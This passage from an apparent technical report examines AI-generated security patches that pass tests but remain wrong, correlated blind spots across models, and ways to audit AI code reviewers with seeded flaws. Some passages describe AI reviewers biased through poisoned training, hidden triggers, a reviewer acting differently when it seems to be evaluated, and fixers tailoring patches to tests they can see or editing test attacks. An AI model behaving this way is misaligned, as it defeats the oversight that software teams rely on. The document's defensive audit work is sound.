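| 65 | Overflows | Refuses | Refuses |
| 100 | Overflows | Refuses | Refuses |

Only the test with −1 separates the two fixes. It should confirm that the function returns the error, since a program can avoid crashing for other reasons. The tests with 0 and 64 catch a fix that rejects inputs it should accept.

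If the fixer had written `len > sizeof buffer` instead of `len > 64`, C would have converted the length to an unsigned number before comparing, and the check would have rejected −1. This kind of mistake is easy to overlook in review because the two versions look equivalent to anyone who doesn't have that rule in mind.

Human developers make similar mistakes. Iranmanesh and colleagues describe a 2016 fix in plexus-utils, a library used in building Java software, that was meant to stop an archive from writing files outside its target folder. The fix compared the text of two file paths, so it also accepted a neighbouring folder whose name began with the target folder's name. The project didn't correct this until 2025. The 2016 fix did stop the attack in the original report, so replaying that attack during those years would have made the fix look successful.

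### From GenProg to the AI Cyber Challenge

Researchers knew about this problem before language models wrote patches. GenProg, an early repair tool, tried variations of a program until one passed the tests. In 2015, Qi and others re-examined the patches from GenProg and two similar tools for a set of 105 defects. Long and Rinard (2016) report in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* that GenProg had correct patches for only two of the defects, while for 16 it had patches that passed the tests but were wrong.

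Most of the passing patches from the three tools amounted to deleting a feature. Qi and others then built Kali, which could only delete features, and *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (2019) reports that Kali produced at least as many correct patches as the earlier tools. Some of the test set-ups were also faulty. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which the tools were repairing the PHP interpreter, and the patched interpreter helped to check its own test results.

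Current tools are far more capable than those. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. The seven systems worked for about 143 hours on real C and Java projects in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. DARPA reports that they found 54 of these flaws and patched 43. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives an average of 45 minutes to patch a flaw, but it puts the number of known flaws at 70 instead of 63. The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first counted 18, with 11 patches, while Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, with 12 patched.

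The judging was stricter than a rescan. Organisers tested each patch against the crashing inputs that all the teams had found for the same flaw, and *PatchIsland* (2026) reports that they also checked the patches by hand after the competition. Under these rules, 84% of Team Atlanta's patches and 79% of runner-up Trail of Bits's were accurate. Two other teams scored below a third, but mostly because of bursts of invalid submissions on one or two challenges, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the systems write patches.

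Four sets of tests give a better idea of how many patches pass the usual checks but are still wrong. Zhang and colleagues, some of whom had competed, gave the 63 planted flaws to two simpler agents, Claude Code and MultiRetrieval, both running a 2025 model. Two experts then reviewed every patch that passed. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) repeats the test with ten newer pairings of agent and model. Shen and colleagues used 213 altered versions of old flaws in C and C++ projects. They tested each patch on further crashing inputs and checked whether it behaved the same on harmless inputs as a reference fix they had prepared by hand. Iranmanesh and colleagues had one AI agent patch 101 known flaws and another attack the patched programs.

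| Study and fixer | First check | Closer check | Passed the first, failed the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: Claude Code | Build, project tests, reported crash | Expert review | 20 of 53 (38%) |
| Zhang and colleagues: MultiRetrieval | Build, project tests, reported crash | Expert review | 26 of 57 (46%) |
| Team Atlanta: ten combinations | Build, project tests, reported crash | Manual review | About 20–40%, depending on the combination |
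| Shen and colleagues: Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Reported crash | Related crashes, harmless inputs, project tests | About 39% |
| Iranmanesh and colleagues: Claude Haiku 4.5 | Original attack | New attacks on the patched program | 41 of 99 (41%) |

The rows aren't directly comparable because only the first three use the same flaws. Those three show progress, from 33 of the 63 flaws correctly fixed by Claude Code with the 2025 model to about 45 by the best combination in February 2026. Shen and colleagues deliberately chose hard tasks, in which the cause of the flaw lay outside the functions in the crash report. Wu and colleagues point out that comparing a patch with a single reference can reject a valid alternative. Iranmanesh and colleagues treat 41% as an upper limit because they used a small model and didn't check automatically that every new attack was really different from the old one.

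Some other results may be too favourable. In the older test set, Shen and colleagues found that about a quarter of the agents' patches closely resembled the developers' original fixes, which the models had probably seen in training. They therefore moved the old flaws into newer versions of the projects and rewrote the surrounding code. Codex stopped the reported crash in 97.2% of the resulting tasks, but only 59.2% of its patches passed every check.

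Team Atlanta also sorted the 145 wrong patches in its review by type, and a patch could be counted under more than one. The most common problem, with 55 entries, was a change to the program's normal behaviour. Another 38 entries were for patches that treated the symptom and left the cause, and 28 were for a missing or inadequate check, like the one that doesn't account for negative lengths.

Human fixes are the natural comparison, but estimates of their quality vary widely. *SoK: Towards Effective Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2025) cites a study in which about 12% of security patches were defective: 7% left part of the flaw in place and 5% added a new one. Iranmanesh and colleagues found apparent gaps in the official fixes for 40 of the 101 flaws they studied, and the projects later closed 14 such gaps. Much of the difference probably comes from how hard the researchers looked, which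 is also a reason to be cautious about any low error rate reported for AI fixes.

### Honest errors, misleading input and biased fixers

As far as anyone knows, nobody was trying to mislead the fixers in these tests. AI models also write insecure code from scratch without any manipulation. Underhill (2026), in *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security*, reports that the security company Veracode found AI-generated code still vulnerable, although its syntax was nearly perfect. Veracode sells tools for finding such flaws, so it has an interest in the result. Its tests also don't measure how well models repair code, so they are useful here only as a baseline. Models produce insecure code too often for one bad fix to be evidence of manipulation.

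The incomplete length check could arise in three ways. The model might make an honest error and fail to account for negative numbers. It might be misled by a bug report that describes the problem as "captions over 64 bytes", whether the report's author was careless or wanted the flaw to survive. Or someone might have biased the fixer in advance, through its training, settings or software, to leave this kind of flaw half repaired.

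Honest errors occur outside experiments. The plexus-utils fix is a human example in released software, and GitHub warns Autofix users to expect incomplete fixes. There appears to be no confirmed public case of the other two in a fix that a project accepted. Cloudflare found misleading text in real scripts, but it was addressed to AI systems that judge code, not ones that repair it. The nearest evidence of a fixer biased in advance is Mada's experiment with poisoned training, where the planted change was harmless.

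The patch may be identical in all three cases, so a team has to look at how the fixer produced it. A repeated mistake isn't enough to show bias. The 145 wrong patches in Team Atlanta's review were concentrated in 34 of the 63 flaws, and many agents made the same error on a challenge based on Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic. They relied on the length stated in the packet, which an attacker controls. These agents used models from several companies, so a shared weakness is a much more likely explanation than coordinated sabotage.

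A record of everything the fixer read makes the investigation easier. The team can run the fixer several times with the bug report's explanation and several times without it. If the bad fix appears mainly with the explanation, the explanation probably influenced it. If it appears either way, but only with one model, the cause could be an ordinary weakness or a bias in that model. The team can reject the patch before settling this, but the answer affects whether it should recheck the fixer's earlier work.

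### How to verify a fix

Before accepting a fix, someone should reproduce the flaw in the original code. A static analyser's alert doesn't include a failing input, so a person or an AI agent has to write one. The agent that Iranmanesh and colleagues used did so for 99 of 101 flaws. A timeout or a broken test should count as no result, because a test that never reaches the flaw won't crash either.

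*The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes a check with one more stage. The flaw must appear before the fix, disappear after it, and return when someone removes the fix. Passing is good evidence that the patch caused the change. All 23 patches from the paper's prototype passed, although the results came from the AI's own record of the runs. The paper doesn't claim that the check measures correctness in general. The incomplete length fix would also pass, because a length of 100 would cause a crash before the fix, no crash after it, and a crash again once the fix was removed.

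Testing related inputs exposes a fix like that one. For a numerical limit, a developer can take a few minutes to write tests at and just beyond each end of the range. A fuzzer can help with more complicated inputs. Shen and colleagues started one from the reported crash and ran it for ten minutes, and it found a median of 33 more crashing inputs per flaw. A second fuzzer that explored the program more broadly found a median of four. A fuzzer won't report a missing ownership check, so the related tests for that flaw would try to replace, rename and delete another user's photo through every page that offers those actions.

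An AI agent can also look for ways around the fix. In the system that Iranmanesh and colleagues built, each successful attack becomes a test that later versions of the fix must pass. They compared this system with the same model writing a fix in one pass. On attacks that neither had seen, the system's fixes blocked 85% on average, up from 78% for the one-pass fixes. The cost rose from $0.45 to $2.09 per flaw, which is cheap for security work. However, an agent's failure to find an attack doesn't prove that none exist.

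A fix must also preserve normal behaviour. *EviRepair* (2026) describes a system that lists the inputs a patch must block and those that must work as before, then runs them all. For the photo site, every caption from 0 to 64 bytes should produce the same result before and after the change. The old program may have handled some valid inputs wrongly, as mruby did, so a person should examine each difference before deciding whether it is a fault.

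The fixer shouldn't control the tests used to judge its work. Iranmanesh and colleagues automatically undo any change their fixer makes to the test attacks. In *EviRepair*, a separate reviewing agent is given the patch and the test results but not the fixer's reasoning, so a persuasive explanation can't sway it. Keeping some tests hidden until the patch is final also helps, because a fixer may tailor its change to any test it can see.

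Separating the roles is less useful if one model fills both. Wu and colleagues warn that a newly generated test can repeat the misunderstanding that produced the bad patch, and a model that missed negative lengths in the fix may miss them in the test. A different model, a fuzzer or a human tester is more likely to test for them. Team Atlanta also had a model choose the best of several agents' patches. The chosen patches were consistently at least as good as the best single agent's, and three candidates were enough. But the model could choose a correct patch only if one of the agents had written one.

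Finally, a person should confirm the cause. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) says expert review is usually reliable but takes too much work for the current backlog of flaws. Zhang and colleagues spent about a person-week on the patches from each of their two agents. A small team could reserve this review for fixes to security-critical code.

The reviewer also needs to ask what caused the flaw and why the change removes it for every input and every route through the program. Iranmanesh and colleagues had two people examine each patch for side effects, weakened protections and new risks, without knowing which system had written it. The reviewers rejected one of the 99 patches that reached them, but 22 of the 98 they accepted still allowed at least one hidden attack that the official fix blocked. In the caption example, "the caption was too long" explains the crash at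 100 but not the one at −1. Both happened because the program never checked that the length was between 0 and 64, and a reviewer who has written that down can see that the first fix checks only one of those limits.

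## Does a biased tool leave software less secure than no tool?

Running a biased scanner usually leaves software with fewer flaws than running no scanner. The danger is that a team drops other checks because it trusts the scanner, or that an attacker knows which flaws the scanner misses.

In the earlier example of 1,000 changes, 50 contained a given flaw, and a scanner with 90% recall left it in about 0.5% of those that passed. Now suppose someone has biased the scanner so that its recall for this flaw is really 10%. It stops 5 flawed changes and passes the other 45:

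$$\frac{45}{995} \approx 4.5\%$$

The team still believes the figure is 0.5%, so it underestimates the risk by a factor of nine. It could underestimate it even more by reasoning from the scanner's reports. Assuming 90% recall, the team would infer from five reports that there were between five and six flawed changes in total, and that about 0.06% of the passed changes were flawed, when the true figure is about 80 times higher.

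Even so, 5% of the changes were flawed before the scan, so the biased scanner lowered the risk slightly. A team that ignored its clean results would lose only the cost of running it.

### Fewer flaws can still suit an attacker

Real programs have many kinds of flaw. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, including 2 of a kind that the scanner always misses. The scanner finds 90% of the other 98, and human reviewers find 30% of each kind. The table gives the average number of flaws left under each arrangement. For the last row, we assume that people are as likely to find a flaw the scanner missed as any other.

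| Checks | Flaws left | Left of the kind the scanner always misses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 2 |
| Human review only | 70 | 1.4 |
| Scanner only | 11.8 | 2 |
| Scanner and human review | 8.3 | 1.4 |

If reviewers mostly notice the same easy flaws as the scanner, human review adds less. In the worst case, the scanner also finds every flaw that reviewers find among the other 98, and the two together leave 11.2 flaws. The last column doesn't change, because the scanner finds none of the flaws counted there.

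Replacing human review with the scanner cuts the number of surviving flaws from 70 to about 12, but it raises the chance that a flaw in the blind spot survives from 70% to 100%. An attacker who knows the blind spot knows what kind of flaw to look for and, if they can submit code, can add more of the same kind.

Whether the software is less secure depends on how much more harm a flaw in the blind spot does than an ordinary one. If it does k times as much, the harm left is

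$$\text{human review only: } 68.6 + 1.4k \qquad \text{scanner only: } 9.8 + 2k$$

The scanner alone is worse than human review alone only when k is greater than 98. That is a high value, but a determined attacker could reach it. If attackers find and use one ordinary flaw in 100, and someone uses every flaw in the blind spot, then k is 100. For a project that nobody has singled out, k is probably much closer to 1, and the scanner is far better than human review. A team that keeps both checks is left with 6.9 + 1.4k, which is less than with human review alone for any k.

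### When many projects share a tool

Knowing a blind spot is also more useful to an attacker when more projects rely on the same tool. Suppose 1,000 projects are split equally among ten scanners, each with a different blind spot. Someone who learns one of the blind spots can use it against 100 projects. If all 1,000 projects use the same scanner, that person can use it against all of them, even if the average number of missed flaws per project is the same.

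Thousands of organisations already run Copilot's reviewer on every pull request, so an undiscovered bias in it could affect all of them. Products with different names may also run on the same model and share its biases. But a popular tool has more users who might notice a problem, and its supplier can correct it for everyone at once.

### Do different models miss the same flaws?

A second scanner helps only to the extent that it catches flaws the first one misses. If the first misses a share m of all flaws, and the second misses a share c of those, together they miss m × c. Two scanners that each catch 90% of flaws, with independent misses, would together miss 1%. If the second missed half of what the first missed, they would together miss 5%.

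It is a poor assumption that language models make mistakes independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their mistakes tend to coincide, especially when the models are accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports that, on one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If each question had three equally likely wrong answers, they would match by chance 33% of the time.

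Those were mostly multiple-choice questions, but tests on code had similar results. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports that every model tested failed on some of the same samples. On one of its benchmarks, seven models missed between 6 and 20 of 78 flawed samples. If misses at those rates were independent, the chance of all seven models missing even one sample in common would be about 1 in 25,000. In some of these failures, models confused one kind of flaw with another, so they may have noticed a problem but misnamed it. The paper also argues for specialised security models, and a specialised model came first in its table.

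A smaller test had more varied results. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) gave models four plugins for WordPress, the website software, each with a known flaw. No model found the flaw in one plugin, while every model found the flaw in another at least once. On a third, the smaller models that the researchers ran themselves outperformed the leading commercial ones. Adding a weaker model can therefore occasionally help, but four flaws are too few to estimate how often.

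The results seem to conflict with Echo's comparison, in which three models agreed on only one of 121 potential issues. Markovic (2026), in *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings*, reports similarly low agreement in research from Contrast Security, which sells security tools. However, neither total includes flaws that every tool missed, so tools that rarely agree could still miss many of the same flaws. Models searching a large project may also look in different places, while models given the same short program succeed or fail largely according to how hard the flaw is to find.

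Song's experiment is closer to the practical choice between running one model twice and running two different models. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work, including 10 code modules, and each piece contained five planted errors. Song measured the overlap between two reviews as the number of errors both found, divided by the number that at least one found. The overlap was 52% for separate reviews by Claude and between 37% and 46% for reviews by different models. The gap is modest because even a single model finds different errors from one run to the next.

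One review by Claude and one by another model together found 57% of the planted errors, while two reviews by Claude found 43%. But two reviews by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer. A cheap model from another developer was no better than Claude. The study has a single author, Song, who couldn't fully verify the records of Claude's reviews. Most of the errors weren't security flaws.

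*Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) tested three models at Airbnb on flaws from the company's own code. GPT-5.5 did best when reviewing the pull requests that had introduced the flaws (it found 57% of 40), and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best when searching the whole project (69% of 49). One family of models was better at working out how an attacker could exploit something odd in the code, while the other read more files and searched more widely. The samples are small, but the results suggest that models can miss different flaws, and for different reasons.

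Giving a tool the code in a different form may also help. *Enhancing LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection via Representation-Aware Logical Ensemble* (2026) compared models that received functions as ordinary source code, as a tree of their grammatical structure, or as a map of the possible paths through them. The source-code model raised more false alarms but often caught flaws that the others missed.

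Most of these measurements concern flaws that are hard for every model to find, but a second tool is unlikely to share a deliberate bias unless the two use the same model or learned from the same poisoned data. In the example above, an unbiased second scanner with 90% recall for every kind of flaw would leave an average of 0.2 of the two targeted flaws, compared with 1.4 for human review. A second model may therefore be a better defence against sabotage than against ordinary misses, provided the team checks that it has a separate origin. However, a saboteur could choose a kind of flaw that most models have difficulty finding.

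The second tool also has to check the code without seeing the first scanner's result. Liu and Gao showed that models readily accept another tool's false reassurances, so a second tool that sees a clean result may repeat the first scanner's mistake.

### When one model writes, reviews and fixes the code

Using one model to write, review and fix code removes much of this protection. If the model hasn't learned that a website should limit uploads, it may leave out the limit, fail to flag the omission in review, and leave it out again when fixing another flaw. A bias introduced in training could affect all three steps in the same way, though a bias in reviewing code doesn't necessarily extend to writing it.

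Models may also overrate their own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), models wrote patches for real software problems and rated them for correctness from 0 to 10. They gave their own patches higher ratings than identical patches attributed to other models. Starting the review in a new session, without the conversation in which the model wrote the code, helped little in Song's experiment. F1 rose from 27.1% to 28.6%, which could be chance.

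Self-review sometimes helps. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) had Codex and Claude review their own solutions to programming problems, and the review helped Codex but not Claude. The paper's likely explanation is that Claude had already checked more of its work while writing, so a second look had less to add. A self-review that finds no problems can therefore mean either that the code was good or that the reviewer had no new ideas.

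Having several models write the same program independently updates N-version programming, an old technique for making software more reliable. Each version runs on the same input, and the majority answer wins. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested this with twelve models and 224 problems. The models often failed on the same inputs, and voting achieved less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. No group of models beat the best single model. Programs from the same model were the most likely to fail together.

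AI models that repair vulnerabilities show a similar pattern. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) tested 14 models on 56 flaws, and only two of the flaws were successfully patched by exactly one model. The rest were patched by several models or by none. Many of those models are small and now outdated, so the overlap may differ today, but adding a fourth or fifth similar model would probably give a team little extra protection.

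### Do people check less once they have AI?

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) found that people with access to an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than people without one, yet were more likely to believe their code was secure. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) reports a smaller effect from another early experiment, by Sandoval and others, in which programmers writing C with an assistant produced about 10% more security bugs.

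These results are now mainly of historical interest, because assistants have improved so much. Both experiments also studied people writing code. Neither tested whether reviewers stop looking for flaws after a clean scan, which matters most for false assurance.

Research on other kinds of automation suggests that some reviewers would miss flaws because a tool reported none. Liu and Gao summarise work that separates errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. A false clean result would cause errors of omission. In some experiments, people relied less on an AI when they had to make their own decision before seeing its recommendation. A project could do the same by hiding the AI's review until the human reviewer has submitted comments, although this would slow down simple changes.

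*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence. It followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer. By the end of the study, the firm labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI. It had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

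The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a person's comment fell from 39% to 21%, while the share that a person approved without commenting stayed at about 50%.

Because the total had tripled, the number of pull requests that nobody reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The number with a human comment also rose, by about two-thirds, so people were reviewing more than before but couldn't keep up. We can't tell from He and colleagues' figures how much of the missing review was due to trust in the AI and how much to lack of time. In either case, no human reviewer was there to catch a flaw the AI missed.

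Some signs pointed to continued care. After the new goal, pull requests labelled as AI-written were no less likely than others to get a human review, and they took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work also fell slightly. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that such measures miss many defects. A hidden security flaw usually doesn't break anything, so nobody has a reason to undo the change that introduced it.

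The example of 100 flaws gives a rough idea of the harm thinner review could do. Suppose people find flaws only when they review closely enough to comment, and their recall falls from 30% to about 16%, in proportion to the share of pull requests with comments. The scanner and human reviewers together would then miss 9.9 flaws, up from 8.3. These would include 1.7 flaws of the kind the scanner always misses, up from 1.4. By total count, the software would still be much safer than with human review alone, but an attacker who knows the blind spot would have more flaws to exploit than when people did all the reviewing.

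This was one company with generous AI budgets and an explicit output target, so other firms may have kept more of their human review.

### Are users already wary?

If people already distrust AI tools, a clean result may do less harm than these figures suggest. Two surveys that TechRadar covered in June 2026 seem to support this view. *Less than one in ten of cybersecurity pros trust AI testing tools* (Fadilpašić, 2026) covers the more relevant one. Cobalt, which sells human-led security testing, commissioned the research.

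Infosecurity Magazine's *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%, New Study Finds* reports that Cobalt compared surveys of about 450 cybersecurity professionals in 2025 and 2026. The share of organisations relying entirely on AI automation for testing fell from 29% to 9%. Nearly half (47%) now preferred a mix of AI and human testing, and 78% said fully automated tools had missed critical flaws.

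The data do not fully support the headlines about trust. Cobalt's *2026 AI and Pentesting Pulse Report* (2026) describes the 20-point fall as a drop in full automation "as a preferred approach". Someone can prefer a mix of automated and human testing and still trust the automated part too much. The 78% could also report only the misses they had discovered, so the figure does not measure flaws that are still hidden.

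It isn't clear how Cobalt's respondents were chosen. In *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, its April announcement of a similar survey of 450 professionals, Cobalt says that an outside firm, Emerald Research, collected the answers. Cobalt doesn't explain how Emerald selected people or whether the June figures come from the same survey.

The other survey is less relevant. TechRadar's *Nearly all security bosses are worried about AI safety* reports that 90% of security leaders had concerns about AI-generated code. Salt Security, which sells tools for managing such code, commissioned the survey. According to Salt Security's *AI Coding Assistants and the New Security Challenge* (2026), the polling company Censuswide questioned 100 IT security leaders in the UK and the US between 12 and 15 May. The report doesn't explain how Censuswide found them. If the sample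 were random, the 90% would have a margin of error of about six points, but nothing indicates that it was.

Salt asked about code that AI writes rather than tools that test it, and a manager who worries about AI-written code might buy an AI reviewer for that reason. In the survey, 38% said they depended mainly on manual review for AI-generated code, which is one sign that reliance on people continues. Salt presents this as a problem and recommends more automation, while Cobalt's findings favour human testers. Both conclusions suit what the companies sell. IT Security Guru (2026) notes that Salt published its findings as it launched a new product, Salt Code.

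For a third survey, Pentest-Tools.com, another supplier, questioned 158 testing practitioners in June 2026, all of whom already used AI-assisted tools. *AI pentesting in 2026* (2026) reports that 88% of those who had used AI to generate findings had encountered results that needed a lot of manual checking, and 63% of respondents ranked the false-alarm rate above cost when choosing a tool. The most common use of AI was scanning, at 74%, and only 35% used it to check fixes. The company concludes that practitioners trust AI output only as far as they can verify it. However, a scan that reports no flaws gives them no findings to verify.

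These surveys suggest that many security professionals are cautious, at least about the mistakes they can see. They don't show what a busy developer does when an AI reviewer finds nothing. A company can learn more from its own records. He and his colleagues recommend setting targets for how much code people review and how closely, deciding in advance which changes can skip human review, and tracking the code that people no longer read.

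## Can testing reveal a hidden blind spot?

Testing can reveal a blind spot if the tests include enough flaws of the right kind, but an overall score usually won't. Suppose an AI reviewer finds 90% of all flaws until someone biases it to find only 10% of missing ownership checks, which make up 2% of flaws. Its overall recall becomes

$$0.98 \times 90\% + 0.02 \times 10\% = 88.4\%$$

Even a tester who knew the old figure exactly would need about 2,900 randomly chosen flaws to have an 80% chance of noticing the drop. A test using ten missing ownership checks would be more informative. The biased reviewer would find about one of them, while an unbiased reviewer would find about nine and have less than a 0.2% chance of finding five or fewer.

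Averages can also hide ordinary weaknesses. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten small, inexpensive models on 95 published vulnerabilities from eight open-source projects. Over four runs, the models found 54% of the flaws on average, but the median model found 81% of those in JavaScript and only 31% of those in C. The average would badly mislead a team that writes in C. Even the 31% may overstate the models' ability, because the researchers told them which files to examine. The researchers also work for AISLE, whose own AI tools had found all 95 flaws, so the test leaves out anything those tools miss.

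### An audit step by step

The photo site's developers could audit their AI reviewer with seeded flaws as follows:

1. Choose kinds of flaw by the harm they could do. Missing ownership checks belong on the list even if they are rare.
2. Build matched pairs, each with a flawed program and a repaired version that differs only in the fix.
3. Run both versions. One user should be able to replace another's photo in the flawed version but not in the repaired one.
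4. Keep the answers secret from the tool, its supplier and the people who handle its reports.
5. Insert some of the samples into ordinary work as pull requests that look like any others. Someone outside the team keeps a list of them and makes sure that none is ever released.
6. Report recall and false alarms separately for each kind of flaw.
7. Rewrite some samples without changing what they do, for example by renaming variables or moving the code to another project, and check that the verdicts stay the same.
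8. Repeat the audit whenever the model, its instructions, the settings or the software changes.

The repaired versions let the auditor measure false alarms. They also expose a reviewer that has learned to recognise the auditor's samples, since it would flag both the vulnerable and the repaired version of each one.

Hidden samples test whether the reviewer behaves differently when it appears to be under evaluation, as the Australian Signals Directorate warns AI agents might. Suppose the reviewer finds 29 of 30 flaws in an open test but only 18 of 30 similar flaws in ordinary pull requests. If it were equally good at finding flaws in both settings, a gap that large would occur by chance in only about one in 1,000 audits.

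Hidden testing is slow, though. At two seeded flaws a week, a team needs 30 weeks to reach 60, and the supplier may have changed the model several times by then. A practical compromise is to run a large batch after each update and continue testing a few hidden samples between updates.

Harmless rewriting can reveal that a verdict depends on something irrelevant. If the reviewer flags a missing check in one project but passes the same code under another project's name, the name may be affecting the verdict. Verdicts also change by chance, so the auditor should look for changes that mostly go one way. If six verdicts change and all six go from flagged to passed, chance would produce a split that uneven about 3% of the time. An auditor who tries many kinds of rewriting will see a few such splits by chance, so any suspicion should be confirmed on fresh samples.

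### What LAVA and Magma show about seeding flaws

Writing flaws by hand takes time, so researchers have tried to generate them automatically. *LAVA* (Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues, 2016) describes software that adds memory errors to C programs. The software tracks how a program uses each byte of an ordinary input, looks for bytes that have little effect, and adds code that accesses memory outside a buffer when those bytes have particular values. Each flaw comes with an input that triggers it.

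Running the altered programs was essential because only 10% to 53% of the attempted flaws worked, depending on the program. The lowest figure was for bash, a widely used Linux command shell. An auditor who skipped this check on bash would have blamed the tool for missing flaws that mostly didn't exist.

Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues then ran a fuzzer for five hours on each of 69 working flaws. It found about three-quarters of the flaws that had at least two million triggering values out of 4.3 billion possible ones, and none of the flaws that had 128 or fewer. So even for one kind of flaw, the share a fuzzer finds depends on how rare the triggering inputs are.

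LAVA can't create logic errors such as a missing ownership check. Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer (2020), in *Magma*, criticise LAVA's best-known test set for containing only one simple type of flaw. They took the slower approach of putting real flaws back into recent versions of real programs, mostly by undoing the developers' fixes. Their first collection had 118 flaws in seven programs, but they had inputs that triggered only 54 of them.

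Such a collection needs upkeep. *The Impact of Magma* (Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the team updated the collection in 2025, 57 of its 138 flaws no longer fitted the current code. The repaired collection has 127 flaws in nine programs.

Magma is especially useful for investigating a fuzzer that someone may have altered, because it records how far the fuzzer got with each flaw. A fuzzer reaches a flaw when it runs the faulty code, triggers it when the input meets the conditions for a fault, and detects it when something reports the fault. In 24-hour runs of the new version, three fuzzers together triggered 43 of the 127 flaws, reached another 34 without triggering them, and never reached the remaining 50.

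Each kind of failure suggests a different cause. If a new release stops reaching a flaw, the harness or build options may have changed. If it reaches the flaw but no longer triggers it, the starting inputs may be worse. If it triggers the flaw without reporting it, someone may have turned off a sanitizer. Fuzzers also differ widely for innocent reasons. Of the three in this test, AFL++ triggered 40 flaws, Honggfuzz 28 and libFuzzer 10, so an auditor learns more by comparing a fuzzer with its own earlier releases than with another fuzzer.

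The markers that record this progress can reveal the flaws to the tool being tested. Many fuzzers look for inputs that take a new branch of the program, so a marker that adds a branch could lead them to the flaw. Hazimeh and colleagues therefore designed markers without branches. A file name that hints at the flaw or an unusually tidy piece of code could similarly lead an AI reviewer to it.

### How many flaws are enough?

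The formula for a fuzzer's clean runs works for seeded flaws too. If a tool misses a share m of one kind of flaw, its chance of finding all of 60 seeded flaws is (1 − m)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when

$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 4.9\%$$

If the tool finds all 60 flaws, the auditor can therefore be 95% confident that it misses less than about 5% of flaws of that kind. The table gives the corresponding limit for other numbers of flaws.

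| Seeded flaws of one kind | Limit if the tool finds them all | Limit if it misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

Testing a tool on ten known flaws is enough to reveal a drop in recall from 90% to 10%, but far too few to show that the tool is reliable. The limits also apply to one kind of flaw at a time, so covering ten kinds to the 5% level takes 600 samples, 60 for each. The samples must also represent the flaws that occur in practice, and they must differ from one another, because 60 lightly edited copies of one program are closer to one test than to 60.

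A tool may miss a flaw by chance. In *HoF-Bench*, when a model found a flaw in at least one of four identical runs, 62% of the time it missed the same flaw in at least one other run. Rerunning the misses helps separate chance from a blind spot, because a tool with a 90% chance of finding a flaw on each run has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing it four times in a row. But if the team runs the tool once per pull request, the reported recall should come from a single run.

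A trigger is much harder to find. If it occurs in one case in 1,000, the chance that 1,000 random tests never include it is

$$(1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 37\%$$

If the trigger appears in one of every 1,000 samples, it takes about 3,000 tests to reduce the chance of never encountering it to 5%. If the trigger hides only one kind of flaw, the sample must also contain that flaw. When 2% of samples do, only one in 50,000 has both, and there is a 98% chance that 1,000 tests will include no such sample. Even if a test did include one, the auditor would see a single missed flaw among many.

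These figures assume that the trigger turns up at random, but an attacker could deliberately choose one that never appears in a public test. The best remedy is to test with flaws seeded in the code the team wants to protect. A single test on the Linux kernel would have exposed the poisoned models in Mada's experiment. Likewise, if a trigger depends on the photo site's name or its usual libraries, every sample built from the site's own code will contain it. Testing still can't rule out a trigger that is missing from every sample, however many results come back clean.

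### Estimating what two tools missed

Seeded flaws measure recall only for the kinds of flaw an auditor has thought of. Running two tools on real code gives a rough estimate of how many flaws neither has found. Suppose tool A finds 40 flaws, tool B finds 30, and 20 are the same. B found half of A's flaws, so its recall is apparently about 50%, and its 30 finds should be half of the total:

$$N = \frac{40 \times 30}{20} = 60$$

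The tools found 50 different flaws between them, which leaves an estimated 10 that both missed.

The formula fails when the tools find no defects in common, because it then divides by zero. *Context Engineering* (2026), a paper on working with AI systems, uses a standard correction that adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result. In its example, one reviewer found nothing, the other found 12 defects, and the corrected estimate of the total was 12. That estimate implies that no defects remained to be found, which is hard to believe when one reviewer had missed all 12.

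A shared blind spot causes a more serious error. Suppose the code also contains 40 missing ownership checks that neither tool can recognise. One tool still reports 40 flaws and the other 30, with 20 in common, so the estimate is still 60. The true total is 100, and the tools have missed 50 flaws instead of the 10 that the estimate implies. The estimate is also too low, though by less, whenever the same flaws are easy for both tools to find, because a larger overlap makes the estimate smaller.

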